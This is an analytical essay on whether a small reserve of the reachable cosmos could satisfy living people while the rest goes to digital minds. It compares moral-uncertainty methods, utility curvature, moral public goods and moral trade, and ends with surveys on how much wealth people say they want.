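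The reserve itself is harder to justify in this way. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to the protection that societies give to minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. A related point in the online critique is that few people think disability benefits are unfair to those who don't get them. These comparisons support giving humans enough to live on, even if that is far more than a digital mind needs. They are much weaker support for giving each person 24 million stars. Of the four examples, only the royal family lives in luxury, and many people object to paying for it.

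A better defence is based on how much each individual stands to lose. If the super-beneficiaries divided the human 0.01 per cent among themselves, each would have only about 0.01 per cent more, while the humans would lose everything. This defence works only if the number of digital minds is limited. Shulman and Bostrom expect that, under economic pressure, digital minds will often be deleted and replaced with newer models, so that many die young although they could have lived for a very long time. A small part of the reserve could give a mind facing deletion centuries of life, and its claim would be much stronger than that of a human who wants another star. Limits on reproduction are therefore part of the moral case for the reserve, as well as a practical way to protect it.

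Another way to make the deal last would be to create digital minds that want to uphold it. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of very happy minds with this motivation, who would pass it on to the successors they designed. They worry that it may be wrong to engineer someone's consent in advance. Parents teach their children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object to parents editing a child's genes to guarantee that respect.

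They see two differences between digital minds and engineered children. A programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, since there is often no natural default to leave in place. It may also be possible to add respect for humans without causing the inner conflict that an engineered child might suffer. These differences make the practice less troubling for the minds themselves, but their agreement still wouldn't show that the terms are fair, because the same method could produce minds that gladly accepted slavery. A better test is whether minds that nobody had designed to agree would find the terms reasonable.

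### If possible people do not count

Someone who holds a strict person-affecting view has no moral reason to prefer policy C to policy A if living people would get even slightly more from A. Supporters of the compromise sometimes say that their own selfish desires would be satisfied almost at once, and that the rest of the cosmos could then go to other minds. On a strict view, those desires would have to be fully satisfied, and even then a person could give the rest away but would have no duty to do so.

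Shulman and Bostrom reject the strict view because of what it implies about climate change, but *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that someone can reject the strict view, and believe it is good to spare future people from harm, while still believing it is neutral to create happy people. That person would want to prevent climate change but would have no reason to fill galaxies with super-beneficiaries.

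A more limited reply is that some people who deny any general duty to create happy lives still want the future to contain more happiness than suffering overall. If a great deal of suffering is likely, they may want enough happy super-beneficiaries to outweigh it. This gives them a reason to release part of the cosmos, but only as much as those super-beneficiaries need.

Self-interest may be more persuasive. People with strict person-affecting views are unlikely to control everything, so they may have to share whether or not they see a moral reason to. Also, once super-beneficiaries exist, a person-affecting view counts their well-being in full and might direct most resources to them. The safest course would be never to create any. The philosopher Nicholas Agar made a similar argument in 2010 against creating "posthumans" whose claims could override those of ordinary people.

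The compromise could offer these people a share of the enormous wealth that digital minds would produce. But if machines without conscious experience could do the same work, living people could have that wealth without creating anyone with a claim to it.

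## Formal methods for a decision-maker unsure which view is right

Someone who has weighed the arguments about existing and possible people may still be unsure which side is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty and measure it in credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Suppose an agent must decide how much of the reachable universe to reserve for living people, and has 10 per cent credence in a person-affecting view and 90 per cent in the impartial total view. Following the more probable view would leave living people with nothing, even if the credences were 49 and 51 per cent. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that rules of this kind ignore how much is at stake on each view.

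Methods that take the stakes into account need numbers. Let s be the reserved share, as a fraction of everything within reach. On the person-affecting view, suppose its value is s/(s + k), where k is one millionth. On the impartial view, the value is 1 − s. (The total view also counts living people, but here their well-being is too small a part of the total to matter.)

The number k is the share at which living people have half of what they could ever want. On Ord's count, that share is about 240,000 stars each, so the example assumes that people want a great deal. Even so, the 0.01 per cent in policy C would leave them 99 per cent satisfied.

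### Expected value on a common scale

The most popular method treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. The agent scores each option on each view, multiplies the scores by the credences and picks the option with the highest total. Philosophers call the scores "choiceworthiness" and the method "maximising expected choiceworthiness". In the example, the total is

0.1 × s/(s + k) + 0.9 × (1 − s).

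As s grows from zero, the first term rises steeply and then flattens, while the second falls steadily. The total peaks when the gain from a slightly larger share equals the loss, so 0.1k/(s + k)² = 0.9. The best share is therefore √(k/9) − k, or about 0.033 per cent, which is roughly 80 million stars for each person. At this share, living people get 99.7 per cent of what they could want, and the outcome has 99.97 per cent of the value possible under the impartial view.

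The agent's exact credences matter little. The best share is about 0.01 per cent with 1 per cent credence in the person-affecting view and 0.1 per cent with 50 per cent credence, and living people are at least 99 per cent satisfied either way. The share would shrink much more if people needed fewer resources to be satisfied. If one star were enough to half satisfy a person, an agent with the original credences would reserve about 160,000 stars for each living person.

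These results rely on both scales running from zero to one, but moral views don't come with a shared unit. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord illustrate the problem by comparing a population of four people with a well-being of 50 each to one of 16 people with 25 each. The first is better by 25 units if populations are ranked by average well-being, and the second is better by 200 if they are ranked by total well-being. An agent with equal credence in both views would choose the second. Multiplying the average view's numbers by a million would reverse that choice without changing anything the view implies.

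One solution is to normalise the views by giving each the same distance between its best and worst options, as in the example. Another is to equalise the variance of the scores across all the options, which raises the reserve to about 0.57 per cent if every share from zero to 100 per cent counts equally as an option. Nearly all of those options leave living people almost fully satisfied, so their scores hardly vary, and the method magnifies the small differences that remain.

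Normalisation also makes the answer depend on which options are available. Suppose a treaty already guarantees 99 per cent of the cosmos to impartial uses, so the agent can reserve at most 1 per cent for living people. The full impartial scale now covers only that 1 per cent, and the best share for living people falls from 0.033 to 0.0032 per cent of the cosmos. The treaty only removed options that the agent would have rejected anyway, so it is hard to see why living people should get about a tenth as much.

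### How high stakes swamp the reserve

The agent can avoid normalisation by comparing how the views treat the same people. A person-affecting view and the total view can place the same value on improving an existing person's life and differ only in whether possible people count. An existing person's well-being can then serve as the common unit. Measured in this unit, far more is at stake on the impartial view, because the galaxies could hold so many people. The table shows how the example changes as the impartial stakes grow.

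| Impartial stakes compared with the other side's | Best share for living people | How satisfied they are |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.033% | 99.7% |
| 100 times | 0.0032% | 97% |
| 10,000 times | 0.00023% | 70% |
| 100,000 times | 0.000005% | 5% |
| Over about 111,000 times | 0 | 0% |

The reserve falls to zero because even the first small share of resources has limited value to living people. The curve s/(s + k) is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/k, or one million. Weighted by a credence of 10 per cent, that slope becomes 100,000. The loss on the impartial side is 0.9 times the ratio of the stakes. When the ratio is above about 111,000, this loss exceeds 100,000 and the agent does better to give living people nothing.

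This is an instance of a general result from Greaves and Ord (2017). They show that as the number of possible lives grows, an agent who maximises expected value ends up choosing what the total view (or a close relative of it) recommends, however small the agent's credence in it. This happens because the stakes grow without limit on the total view but not on the others.

In one of their examples, humanity could settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each. Each planet would have a tenth of the Earth's population, living half as well. Together these lives are worth a billion years of life on Earth (100,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 × 0.5). Settlement would reduce present people's quality of life by 10 per cent for a century, a loss worth ten years. The stakes are therefore 100 million times as large on the total view, and a credence in it of about one in 100 million is enough to favour settlement. If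 the ratio were that large in the reserve example, the agent would leave living people with nothing unless the credence in the person-affecting view was above 99 per cent.

A larger universe doesn't weaken the case for the reserve. Twice as many galaxies would double the impartial stakes but also halve k, since living people would want the same number of stars as before, so the two effects cancel out. The result depends on how much well-being the reserved stars could produce if they were not reserved, which is the comparison Haggstrom insisted on. If each star could run 10²⁵ digital minds, as Arbital estimates, the reserve fails by an enormous margin.

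Critics call this kind of result fanaticism, because a view that the agent finds very unlikely can determine the decision if the stakes are enormous on that view. Greaves and Ord discuss whether this discredits the method. They contrast home insurance, where it is sensible to act on a chance well below 1 per cent, with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises any reward you care to name. They think space settlement is more like insurance, because a fair-minded person should probably have at least 1 per cent credence in the total view and its relatives, and because the method overrides only mild preferences in this case. The second reason doesn't apply to the reserve, since few people have only a mild preference against everyone alive getting nothing. Greaves and Ord accept that it is not unreasonable to reject the method because of such results.

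High stakes could also count against filling the galaxies. On critical-level views, an extra life makes the world better only if its well-being is above some threshold. An agent with 40 per cent credence in the total view and 10 per cent in a critical-level view should choose as if they had 50 per cent credence in a critical-level view with a threshold one fifth as high. If most of the new lives would fall below that lower threshold, swamping would lead the agent to prevent them.

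### Bargaining between views

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the weighted sum with an imaginary negotiation between representatives of the different views. They use the mathematician John Nash's solution, which is the option with the largest product of the sides' gains over a fallback. The fallback is what happens if the negotiators fail to agree.

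Suppose first that the two sides have equal weight and that each gets zero if they fail to agree. The product is then s(1 − s)/(s + k), which is largest when s² + 2ks − k = 0. The best share is about 0.1 per cent, and each side gets 99.9 per cent of what it could have had.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also give more weight to more probable views, by raising each view's gain to the power of the agent's credence in that view. This brings the share down to 0.033 per cent, the same as with normalised expected value. The results match because, when both sides are close to their maximum, a small loss to either reduces the weighted product by almost the same proportion as it reduces the weighted sum.

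Bargaining avoids swamping because the result doesn't depend on the units used to score each view. If the agent multiplies every impartial score by 100 million, the product for every possible share also becomes 100 million times as large, so the same share still wins. The impartial representative therefore can't gain influence by claiming that more is at stake.

The main weakness is the choice of fallback, the outcome if the negotiation fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that the negotiation is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what that outcome would be. One of their suggestions is a lottery in which each view's chance of deciding everything equals the agent's credence in it. Living people would then have a 10 per cent chance of getting the whole cosmos. This fallback is better for the impartial side than getting nothing, so the weighted solution drops to 0.011 per cent. If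 the fallback instead left living people in possession of everything, their representative would have nothing to gain from negotiating and would concede nothing.

Another problem with bargaining is that its result depends on how many decisions the agent considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate a million dollars to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of extinction. She is torn between a utilitarian view, on which the choice about money matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the choice about killing matters far more. If she considers both choices together, then under bargaining she should fund the work on extinction and not kill anyone, which almost satisfies both views. If she considers them separately, she should toss a coin each time.

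The same thing would happen with galaxies. An agent who bargained over them one at a time, with weights equal to the credences, would give living people a 10 per cent chance of getting each one. Living people would end up with about 2 billion galaxies, 300 times as many as if the agent had considered them all together.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that, under bargaining, splitting a charity budget can count as exactly as good as tossing a weighted coin for all of it. Most people who want to split the money would not be equally happy with the coin toss. This matters less for the reserve, since people with satiable wants would much rather have a small certain share than a 10 per cent chance of everything.

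The moral parliament that Newberry and Ord propose adds a vote. Bostrom (2009) had earlier sketched the idea as a metaphor. In the example, the parliament has 10 delegates for the person-affecting view and 90 for the impartial view. The delegates negotiate believing that a ballot drawn at random will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes actually wins. The 90 have a reason to offer the 10 something because they expect a lottery. If they knew the real rule, they could ignore the 10 and vote to reserve nothing.

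Any share between about 0.00001 per cent and 10 per cent would leave both sides better off than the lottery would, and Newberry and Ord give no formula for choosing within that range. They accept that specifying the parliament fully might be as hard as working out the ideal form of government. The parliament's majority preferences can also form a cycle. If three views each have a third of the delegates, majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

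### Starting from a proportional share

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* starts from the idea that an agent should divide resources between moral views in proportion to the credence in each. Suppose a donor has 60 per cent credence in a view that favours global health charities and 40 per cent in one that favours helping future generations. Lloyd thinks the donor should split the money 60 to 40. Maximising expected value would usually send all the money to one cause. Nash bargaining can produce the proportional split if both views value money linearly, but it often gives a different answer if one has diminishing returns, as the person-affecting view does in the reserve example.

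Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop this into a "moral marketplace". Each view's representative owns a proportional share and trades only when both sides gain. They imagine a donor torn equally between a view on which creating people is good and one on which it is bad. If one representative funds fertility treatment and the other funds contraception, the effects cancel out. Both would prefer to spend everything on bed nets against malaria, so they agree to.

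In the reserve example, the person-affecting representative starts with 10 per cent of the cosmos, or about 2 billion galaxies. Living people are then 99.999 per cent satisfied. Losing most of those galaxies would still make them very slightly worse off, so their representative has no reason to give any away. Unless the impartial side has something to trade, the reserve stays at 10 per cent, and the impartial side loses a tenth of everything it values.

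Living people could give up most of their reserve in exchange for very little. Reducing it from 10 to 0.1 per cent of the cosmos would lower their satisfaction by about a thousandth. Suppose the impartial representative also controls most of a medical research budget, and could use it to raise living people's chance of surviving long enough to use their share. Raising that chance by a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to compensate them, and the impartial side would gain the other 9.9 per cent.

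If 0.1 per cent fully satisfied living people's wants, their representative would be indifferent to the other 9.9 per cent. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which George could spend his savings on a car or on saving a child's life. He mostly believes in a common-sense morality that permits either, but has some credence in a utilitarian view that requires the donation. They conclude that George may donate all his savings, or donate only the utilitarian view's share and spend the rest on the car. By the same reasoning, the agent would be permitted, but not required, to give up the unwanted galaxies.

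The marketplace gives a very different answer if the agent has to choose a single policy for the whole cosmos. For choices that cannot be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the agent's credence. The person-affecting representative would then have a 90 per cent chance of getting nothing, and so a strong reason to make a deal. Under the equal-weight Nash solution that Kaczmarek and colleagues use, the reserve would be 0.033 per cent. The recommended share under the same theory is therefore 300 times larger if the agent can divide the galaxies as property than if it must make a single decision about all of them.

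To limit this kind of problem, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that an agent's options should be all the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can make one plan that covers both of her choices, so she should consider them together. An agent who could plan for every galaxy at once should presumably consider all the galaxies together too. But the proposal doesn't settle whether the fallback should be a guaranteed tenth of the galaxies or a one-in-ten chance of all of them.

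Supporters of expected value can object that a proportional share takes too little account of how much good each view's share could do by that view's own standards. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that there may be no meaningful way to compare amounts of good across moral views, and that a good method should look for the best compromise rather than the best gamble. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of expected value in the 2019 version of their paper, but Kaczmarek and colleagues quote them as saying in the version published in 2024 that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

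### What depends on satiable wants

The table compares the methods with satiable wants, as in the example, and with linear wants, where living people's value is simply s.

| Method | Share with satiable wants | Living people's satisfaction | Impartial value | Share with linear wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, equal ranges | 0.033% | 99.7% | 99.97% | 0 |
| Expected value, equal variances | 0.57% | 99.98% | 99.4% | 0 |
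| Nash, equal weights, zero fallback | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 50% |
| Nash, weighted by credence, zero fallback | 0.033% | 99.7% | 99.97% | 10% |
| Nash, weighted by credence, lottery fallback | 0.011% | 99.1% | 99.99% | 10% |
| Marketplace with lottery tickets | 0.033% | 99.7% | 99.97% | 10% |
| Proportional share without trade | 10% | 99.999% | 90% | 10% |
| Expected value, impartial stakes 100 million times larger | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

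In the first six rows, the satiable shares differ by a factor of about 50, but both sides always get more than 99 per cent of what they could have had. An agent who can't decide between these methods therefore loses very little by picking the wrong one. With linear wants, the same six methods give shares ranging from nothing to half the cosmos, and every extra galaxy for one side is a full loss to the other.

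In the last two rows, the compromise fails even if people's wants are satiable. An agent who compares absolute amounts of well-being, as in Haggstrom's objection, can still judge that a tiny reserve gives up too much well-being. A proportional share leaves living people with galaxies that are almost worthless to them unless someone offers a trade.

Logarithmic wants, for which extra resources always add value but less and less of it, fall in between. If a share s gives living people value log(1 + s/k), scaled to run from zero to one, maximising expected value with equal ranges reserves 0.8 per cent of the cosmos for them and leaves them only 65 per cent satisfied. Equal-weight Nash bargaining from a zero fallback reserves 8 per cent and leaves them 82 per cent satisfied. The choice of method matters a great deal in this case, and neither share gives living people nearly everything they want.

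## Economic models of what people do with immense wealth

The formal methods give nearly the same results when living people's wants are satiable but very different results when they are not, so it matters a great deal how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Economists often describe this with a single number, γ (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2ᵞ. Utility is linear if γ is 0 and logarithmic if γ is 1. If γ is 2, utility is −1/c, where c is consumption, and no amount of wealth can raise it above a fixed ceiling.

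### What a small share is worth

Energy use can serve as a rough measure of consumption. People now use about 2.4 kilowatts each. Suppose 8.2 billion people could divide up 2 × 10²¹ stars, all like the Sun. Giving each person one star would multiply their energy use by about 1.7 × 10²³. Dividing 0.01 per cent of the stars equally would multiply it by 4 × 10³⁰, and dividing all of them equally would multiply it by 4 × 10³⁴.

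With logarithmic utility, each tenfold increase in energy use adds the same amount of utility. It takes 23.2 tenfold increases to get from today's energy use to one star each, 30.6 to reach the 0.01 per cent share and 34.6 to reach the whole. One star each therefore gives people 67 per cent of the gain from having everything, and the 0.01 per cent share gives them 88 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other values of γ.

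| γ | Utility | Gain from 0.01% of the cosmos | Gain from one star each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 0.01% | 0.0000000004% |
| 0.5 | Square root | 1% | 0.0002% |
| 0.9 | Slightly straighter than logarithmic | 40% | 7% |
| 1 | Logarithmic | 88% | 67% |
| 1.1 | Slightly more curved than logarithmic | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 2 | −1/c | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Shulman and Bostrom's unexplained "90+%" for policy C is close to the logarithmic result. But a small change in γ lowers that result to 40 per cent or raises it to 99.9 per cent, so the claim that a small share gives people most of what they want depends on γ being at least about 1. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post, puts the measured value at around 1.5. At that value, having one star each would be only about two parts in a trillion worse than having the whole cosmos.

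The logarithmic figure also depends on where people start and what they compare their share with. For someone who already has a star, moving up to the 0.01 per cent share gives 65 per cent of the gain from moving up to an equal part of everything. Someone who hopes to own the whole cosmos alone is 44.5 tenfold steps from that goal, and the 0.01 per cent share covers 69 per cent of them. That person would gamble the share on taking everything if the chance of success were above 69 per cent and losing meant only a return to today's standard of living.

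Logarithmic utility probably exaggerates how much people want such wealth. The economist Charles Jones modelled how much danger people should accept in exchange for the growth that AI might bring. In his models, large gains in consumption can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction if utility is logarithmic, but only a far smaller chance if γ is 2 or more. *The AI Dilemma*, an online extension of Jones's work, gives the upper limits of his bounded utility functions. If γ is 2, a year of life can never be worth more than 7 times what a person now consumes in a year. It is already worth 6 times that consumption, so unlimited wealth would raise its value by only a sixth.

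Someone with that utility function would accept at most a one-in-seven risk of death in exchange for unlimited wealth. With logarithmic utility, the same person would accept a 90 per cent risk of death for a single star, even if the star added nothing to their lifespan, which is a bet hardly anyone would take.

### New goods

All these figures are extrapolated from choices about ordinary sums of money to amounts nobody has ever had. Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that each extra horse adds less utility than the one before and that utility approaches a ceiling. They would be wrong to conclude that the utility of wealth in general has a ceiling, because inventors might later create goods the economists could not imagine.

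In a related paper, Trammell argues that standard models therefore overstate how much growth will turn people from consumption to other goods (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods*, 2023). The compromise depends on that shift, because people are supposed to run out of things to buy for themselves and give up the other galaxies.

But new products would weaken the compromise only if they used enormous amounts of energy or matter. A new kind of music or pleasure might greatly improve people's lives and need only a few kilowatts, so energy is a crude measure of consumption. Trammell (2026) similarly argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technology could advance far faster without much change in the measured growth of national income. A γ estimated from today's spending may be a poor predictor of how people would value a star.

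### How a small linear want takes over

Most people have several kinds of want, which may have different shapes. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor (2026), in *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, model a person who spends money on three things. "Basics" are food, shelter and luxuries for the person's own body. "Self-sims" are things that only this person values, such as simulated copies of themselves. "Consensium" is whatever best satisfies the values that everyone shares, perhaps new civilisations full of flourishing people. The person's utility is

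√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x and y are the dollars this person spends on basics and self-sims, and g is the total that everyone spends on consensium.

The first dollar spent on basics is worth 40 times as much as a dollar spent on self-sims. But once someone has spent x dollars on basics, another dollar of them is worth 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025, the value of a dollar of self-sims, when x reaches $400. Every later dollar goes on self-sims, so someone with $10,000 spends 96 per cent of it on them, and someone with a galaxy spends almost all of it on them.

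Making the linear want much weaker hardly changes this. If self-sims mattered a million times less, spending on basics would stop at $400 trillion instead of $400. Nobody has ever had that much to spend, so the want would not show up in data on current behaviour. But if today's 2.4 kilowatts supports $10,000 of spending a year, a star would support about 10²⁷ dollars, and its owner would still spend less than a trillionth of that on basics. Present behaviour therefore cannot rule out a want that would take up nearly all spending at much greater wealth. For someone with such a want, 0.01 per cent of the cosmos gives only about 0.01 per cent of the possible utility, even though it covers basics in full.

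Whether people have such wants is a separate question. Davidson and colleagues argue from population ethics that, among views meeting some standard conditions, only linear ones make the value of doing good here independent of how much good exists in distant galaxies. This is a reason to think moral value is linear, which the compromise already assumes, but it is not a reason to think anyone should want endless copies of themselves.

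### Paying for what everyone values

In the model, linear selfish wants don't necessarily decide how people use the cosmos. Davidson and colleagues compare three ways of controlling $100 trillion.

| Who controls the money | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
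| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A person acting alone never buys consensium, because they value a dollar of self-sims 5 billion times as much as a dollar of consensium. But if all 10 billion people agree to match each other's spending, each dollar a person contributes buys $10 billion of consensium. That adds 0.05 to the person's utility, twice as much as a dollar of self-sims would. It also adds more than another dollar of basics would once the person has spent $100 on them, so everyone spends $100 on basics and the remaining $9,900 on consensium. Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505.

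As in the compromise, people keep a little for themselves and devote the rest to shared ends, even though their selfish wants can never be fully satisfied. With these weights, however, the deal fails if fewer than 5 billion people take part. Davidson and colleagues think the real ratio between selfish and shared goods might be a few thousand or a few million, in which case much smaller groups could make such a deal. They therefore favour spreading power widely.

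Milton Friedman wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did, but not otherwise. Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, gave this problem its current name and illustrated it with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble values giving a peasant a dollar at only about a cent, so no noble gives. A one-dollar tax on every noble sends the peasants $1,000, which each noble values at about $10, so all the nobles support it.

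However, everyone does even better by letting others pay. In the $100 trillion example, someone who stays out while the rest contribute gets a utility of 755 instead of 505. Davidson and colleagues examine contracts that take effect only if enough people sign. If the contract requires every signature, a single refusal blocks it, but if it requires 90 per cent, each person may hope that enough others will sign. Suppose a thousand people each value consensium 1 per cent as much as self-sims. In the equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their chance of signing, the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value consensium 0.001 per cent as much, it almost always fails, even though success would give each signatory $900 of value for $1.

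Advanced technology could make this worse. A person who expected such a contract could edit their own mind to stop caring about consensium, and the organisers would then have no reason to ask them to pay. Davidson and colleagues conclude that governments with the power to tax are the best solution so far. But a government strong enough to tax galaxies might also be strong enough to take the share that the compromise reserves for people.

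Another possibility is evidential cooperation in large worlds, a proposal about agents who can never communicate. If the universe contains many agents who reason alike, one agent's decision to fund consensium or to free-ride is evidence that the others are deciding the same way. This could lead even a lone dictator to fund consensium. But it requires an unusual theory of rational choice, and Davidson and colleagues disagree with each other about how large the effect would be.

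They also concede several exceptions to their main result:

- Some people may spend a fixed fraction of their money on shared goods, whatever those goods cost. This fits behaviour today, since people rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is more effective than they thought. Coordination would not change what such people spend.
- If people don't coordinate and their selfish wants have diminishing returns, spreading wealth widely can reduce spending on shared goods. A dictator's selfish wants fill up once, whereas those of 10 billion people have to fill up 10 billion times.
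- If selfish wants stop completely at some threshold, a dictator may fund more shared goods than a coordinated population would. This matters little on a cosmic scale. If the threshold were one star, everyone alive would still need only four trillionths of the stars.

People might also agree to fund things that are worthless from an impartial point of view, such as huge nature reserves in space, or even harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. Smaller groups may prefer their own projects. Suppose a nationalist values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as consensium. A deal with a billion compatriots would be worth ten times as much to the nationalist as a deal with all 10 billion people.

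A reader of Christiano's post argued that if people truly valued an end to poverty, governments would cooperate on foreign aid much more than they do, so donors may mostly want to see themselves as good. The reader later admitted overlooking the World Bank and the international target for aid spending. Still, if people support shared goods mostly to look generous, matching each other's contributions would multiply something they don't really want.

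### Moral trade between unlike views

People who share few values can still make moral trades. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, while Paul eats meat and worries about global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to poor people if Paul gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important.

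In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) apply this to MacAskill's division of the cosmos, in which people with common-sense values keep the Milky Way. Total utilitarians would give up only that one galaxy out of 20 billion reachable ones. Even if a majority of humanity held satiable views, satisfying them would take almost none of the available resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore recommend giving a small fraction of all resources to views that are easy to satisfy.

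Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gave an earlier version of the argument. He points out that many egoists might want only one immortal copy of themselves, perhaps with a few backups. Such a person cares mostly about the chance of getting anything at all. If 8.2 billion people had equal chances of winning the whole cosmos, each person's chance would be tiny, but a deal could give everyone a copy. Tomasik compares the deal to insurance and credits Shulman with the point that risk aversion encourages cooperation.

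The argument fails for people with increasing returns. If someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, an even chance of all the matter in the cosmos is worth twice as much to them as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

Two linear views have much less to gain from each other. Suppose a hedonist and a lover of freedom each control a galaxy. Even if they filled both galaxies with beings who were almost perfectly blissful and almost perfectly free, each would only double what they could achieve alone. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal by the standards of a hundred different views, and Davidson and colleagues doubt that this usually exists. But if a million galaxy owners each value shared goods a thousandth as much as their own projects, switching all their spending to shared goods gives each of them a thousandfold gain.

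People with linear views can still trade with each other if they want different materials or places. Tomasik imagines one side that needs planets for their metal and another that needs stars for their energy. Satiable people who own distant galaxies might also sell them to people with linear wants, so an ordinary market would produce something like the compromise. But the buyers might want the galaxies for copies of themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear wants as in the whole population. If 1 per cent of all people were altruists, about 90 per cent of people with linear wants would still not be.

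Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that the timing of a deal matters. Someone with both satiable and linear wants might agree now to a share that covers the satiable ones, because they notice those most. Once they are rich, only the linear wants are left unmet, and these take far more wealth to satisfy. This is a strong reason to settle the division before people become rich, although those who later regret the deal might try to reopen it.

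Ord says such deals need two kinds of trust. Each side must believe that the other will keep its promise, which contracts and inspections can help with. Each must also believe that the other would not have done the same thing anyway, which is much harder to establish. Under the compromise, someone who wanted only one star might give up the rest for nothing, so the impartial side would have a reason to offer very little. That person would then have a reason to pretend to want galaxies. Ord describes a similar problem with someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop.

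Some evidence suggests that ordinary people would accept moral trades. Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* reports two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Participants considered deals in which political opponents would both redirect their donations to a neutral cause. Large majorities were open to this, even when the donations concerned abortion, although people with stronger views were less willing. Participants' main practical worry was whether the other side would keep its word. The deals were small, hypothetical, and between people living under the same legal system, so the results are better evidence of whether people object to the idea than of whether a division of the cosmos would last.

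### Threats

People who can make binding deals can also make binding threats. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Bob is then worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

The damage depends on how heavily suffering weighs against happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats. If good and bad count equally, this lowers the value of the future by only 2 percentage points, because an equal amount of bad replaces 1 per cent of the possible good. If bad counts a hundred times as much, the future becomes worse than nothing.

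Keeping the human share small would reduce this danger but not remove it. If living people held 0.01 per cent of the cosmos and used all of it to carry out threats, the bad they created would have to count about 10,000 times as much as good to cancel out the value of the rest. But even one star could run around 10²⁵ suffering minds, on Arbital's estimate, so a single owner who cared nothing about digital minds could extort a great deal from someone who cared about them. The impartial side might lose many of its galaxies this way even if nobody carried out a threat. Davidson and colleagues add that groups that coordinate around a shared value may be easier to threaten, because a single threat can target them all.

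Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth and that little public research exists, partly because spreading ideas about threats could encourage people to make them. Existing laws against blackmail and extortion don't clearly cover every such threat, and it may be hard to write one that does. They still think preventing these threats is worth a considerable sacrifice. For the compromise, this would probably mean restricting what people may do with their stars as well as how many they may have.

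## Surveys and experiments on whether wants run out

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes supposed that people a century later would be eight times better off. He accepted that human needs may seem insatiable, but he divided them into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, and Keynes thought these might be satisfied sooner than anyone realised. People feel relative needs only because meeting those needs makes them superior to others, and these may well be insatiable, because it takes more to stand out as everyone becomes richer.

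If Keynes was right, a small share of the cosmos could satisfy everyone's absolute needs, but no share could satisfy everyone's relative ones. Surveys can test the claim about absolute needs, but they measure three easily confused things: whether people's happiness levels off as they get richer, whether the amount they say they want levels off, and whether they start to turn down more even when it is free. Someone whose happiness stopped rising at $75,000 a year may still want a million, and someone who says a million is plenty may still accept a galaxy as a gift. Happiness matters for how much living people would lose under the compromise, and the other two matter for whether they would agree to it.

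### How much people say they want

*How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) describes a survey of about 8,000 people in 33 countries, led by the psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno. Participants imagined their "absolutely ideal life", realistic or not, and then chose a prize in a hypothetical lottery. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times larger than the one before. All had the same odds, so choosing a smaller prize didn't improve the chance of winning, and because the money came from a lottery, participants didn't have to imagine working for it.

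Between 8 and 39 per cent of people in each country chose the top prize. In most countries, the majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia, the majority chose $1 million or less. Gender, education and social position made little difference. Younger people and people in countries more accepting of inequality chose the top prize more often.

Someone who chose $10 million turned down $100 billion, 10,000 times as much, when both were free. The survey is therefore evidence about whether people would accept more, as well as about what they say they want. The evidence is weak because the money was imaginary and the question was about an ideal life. With a real $100 billion on offer, a winner could keep $10 million and give away the rest. People who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would use it to help others, although they didn't rank helping others any higher among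 their values. Some apparently unlimited wants may therefore come from a desire to help others, or people may have been looking for a respectable reason to choose $100 billion.

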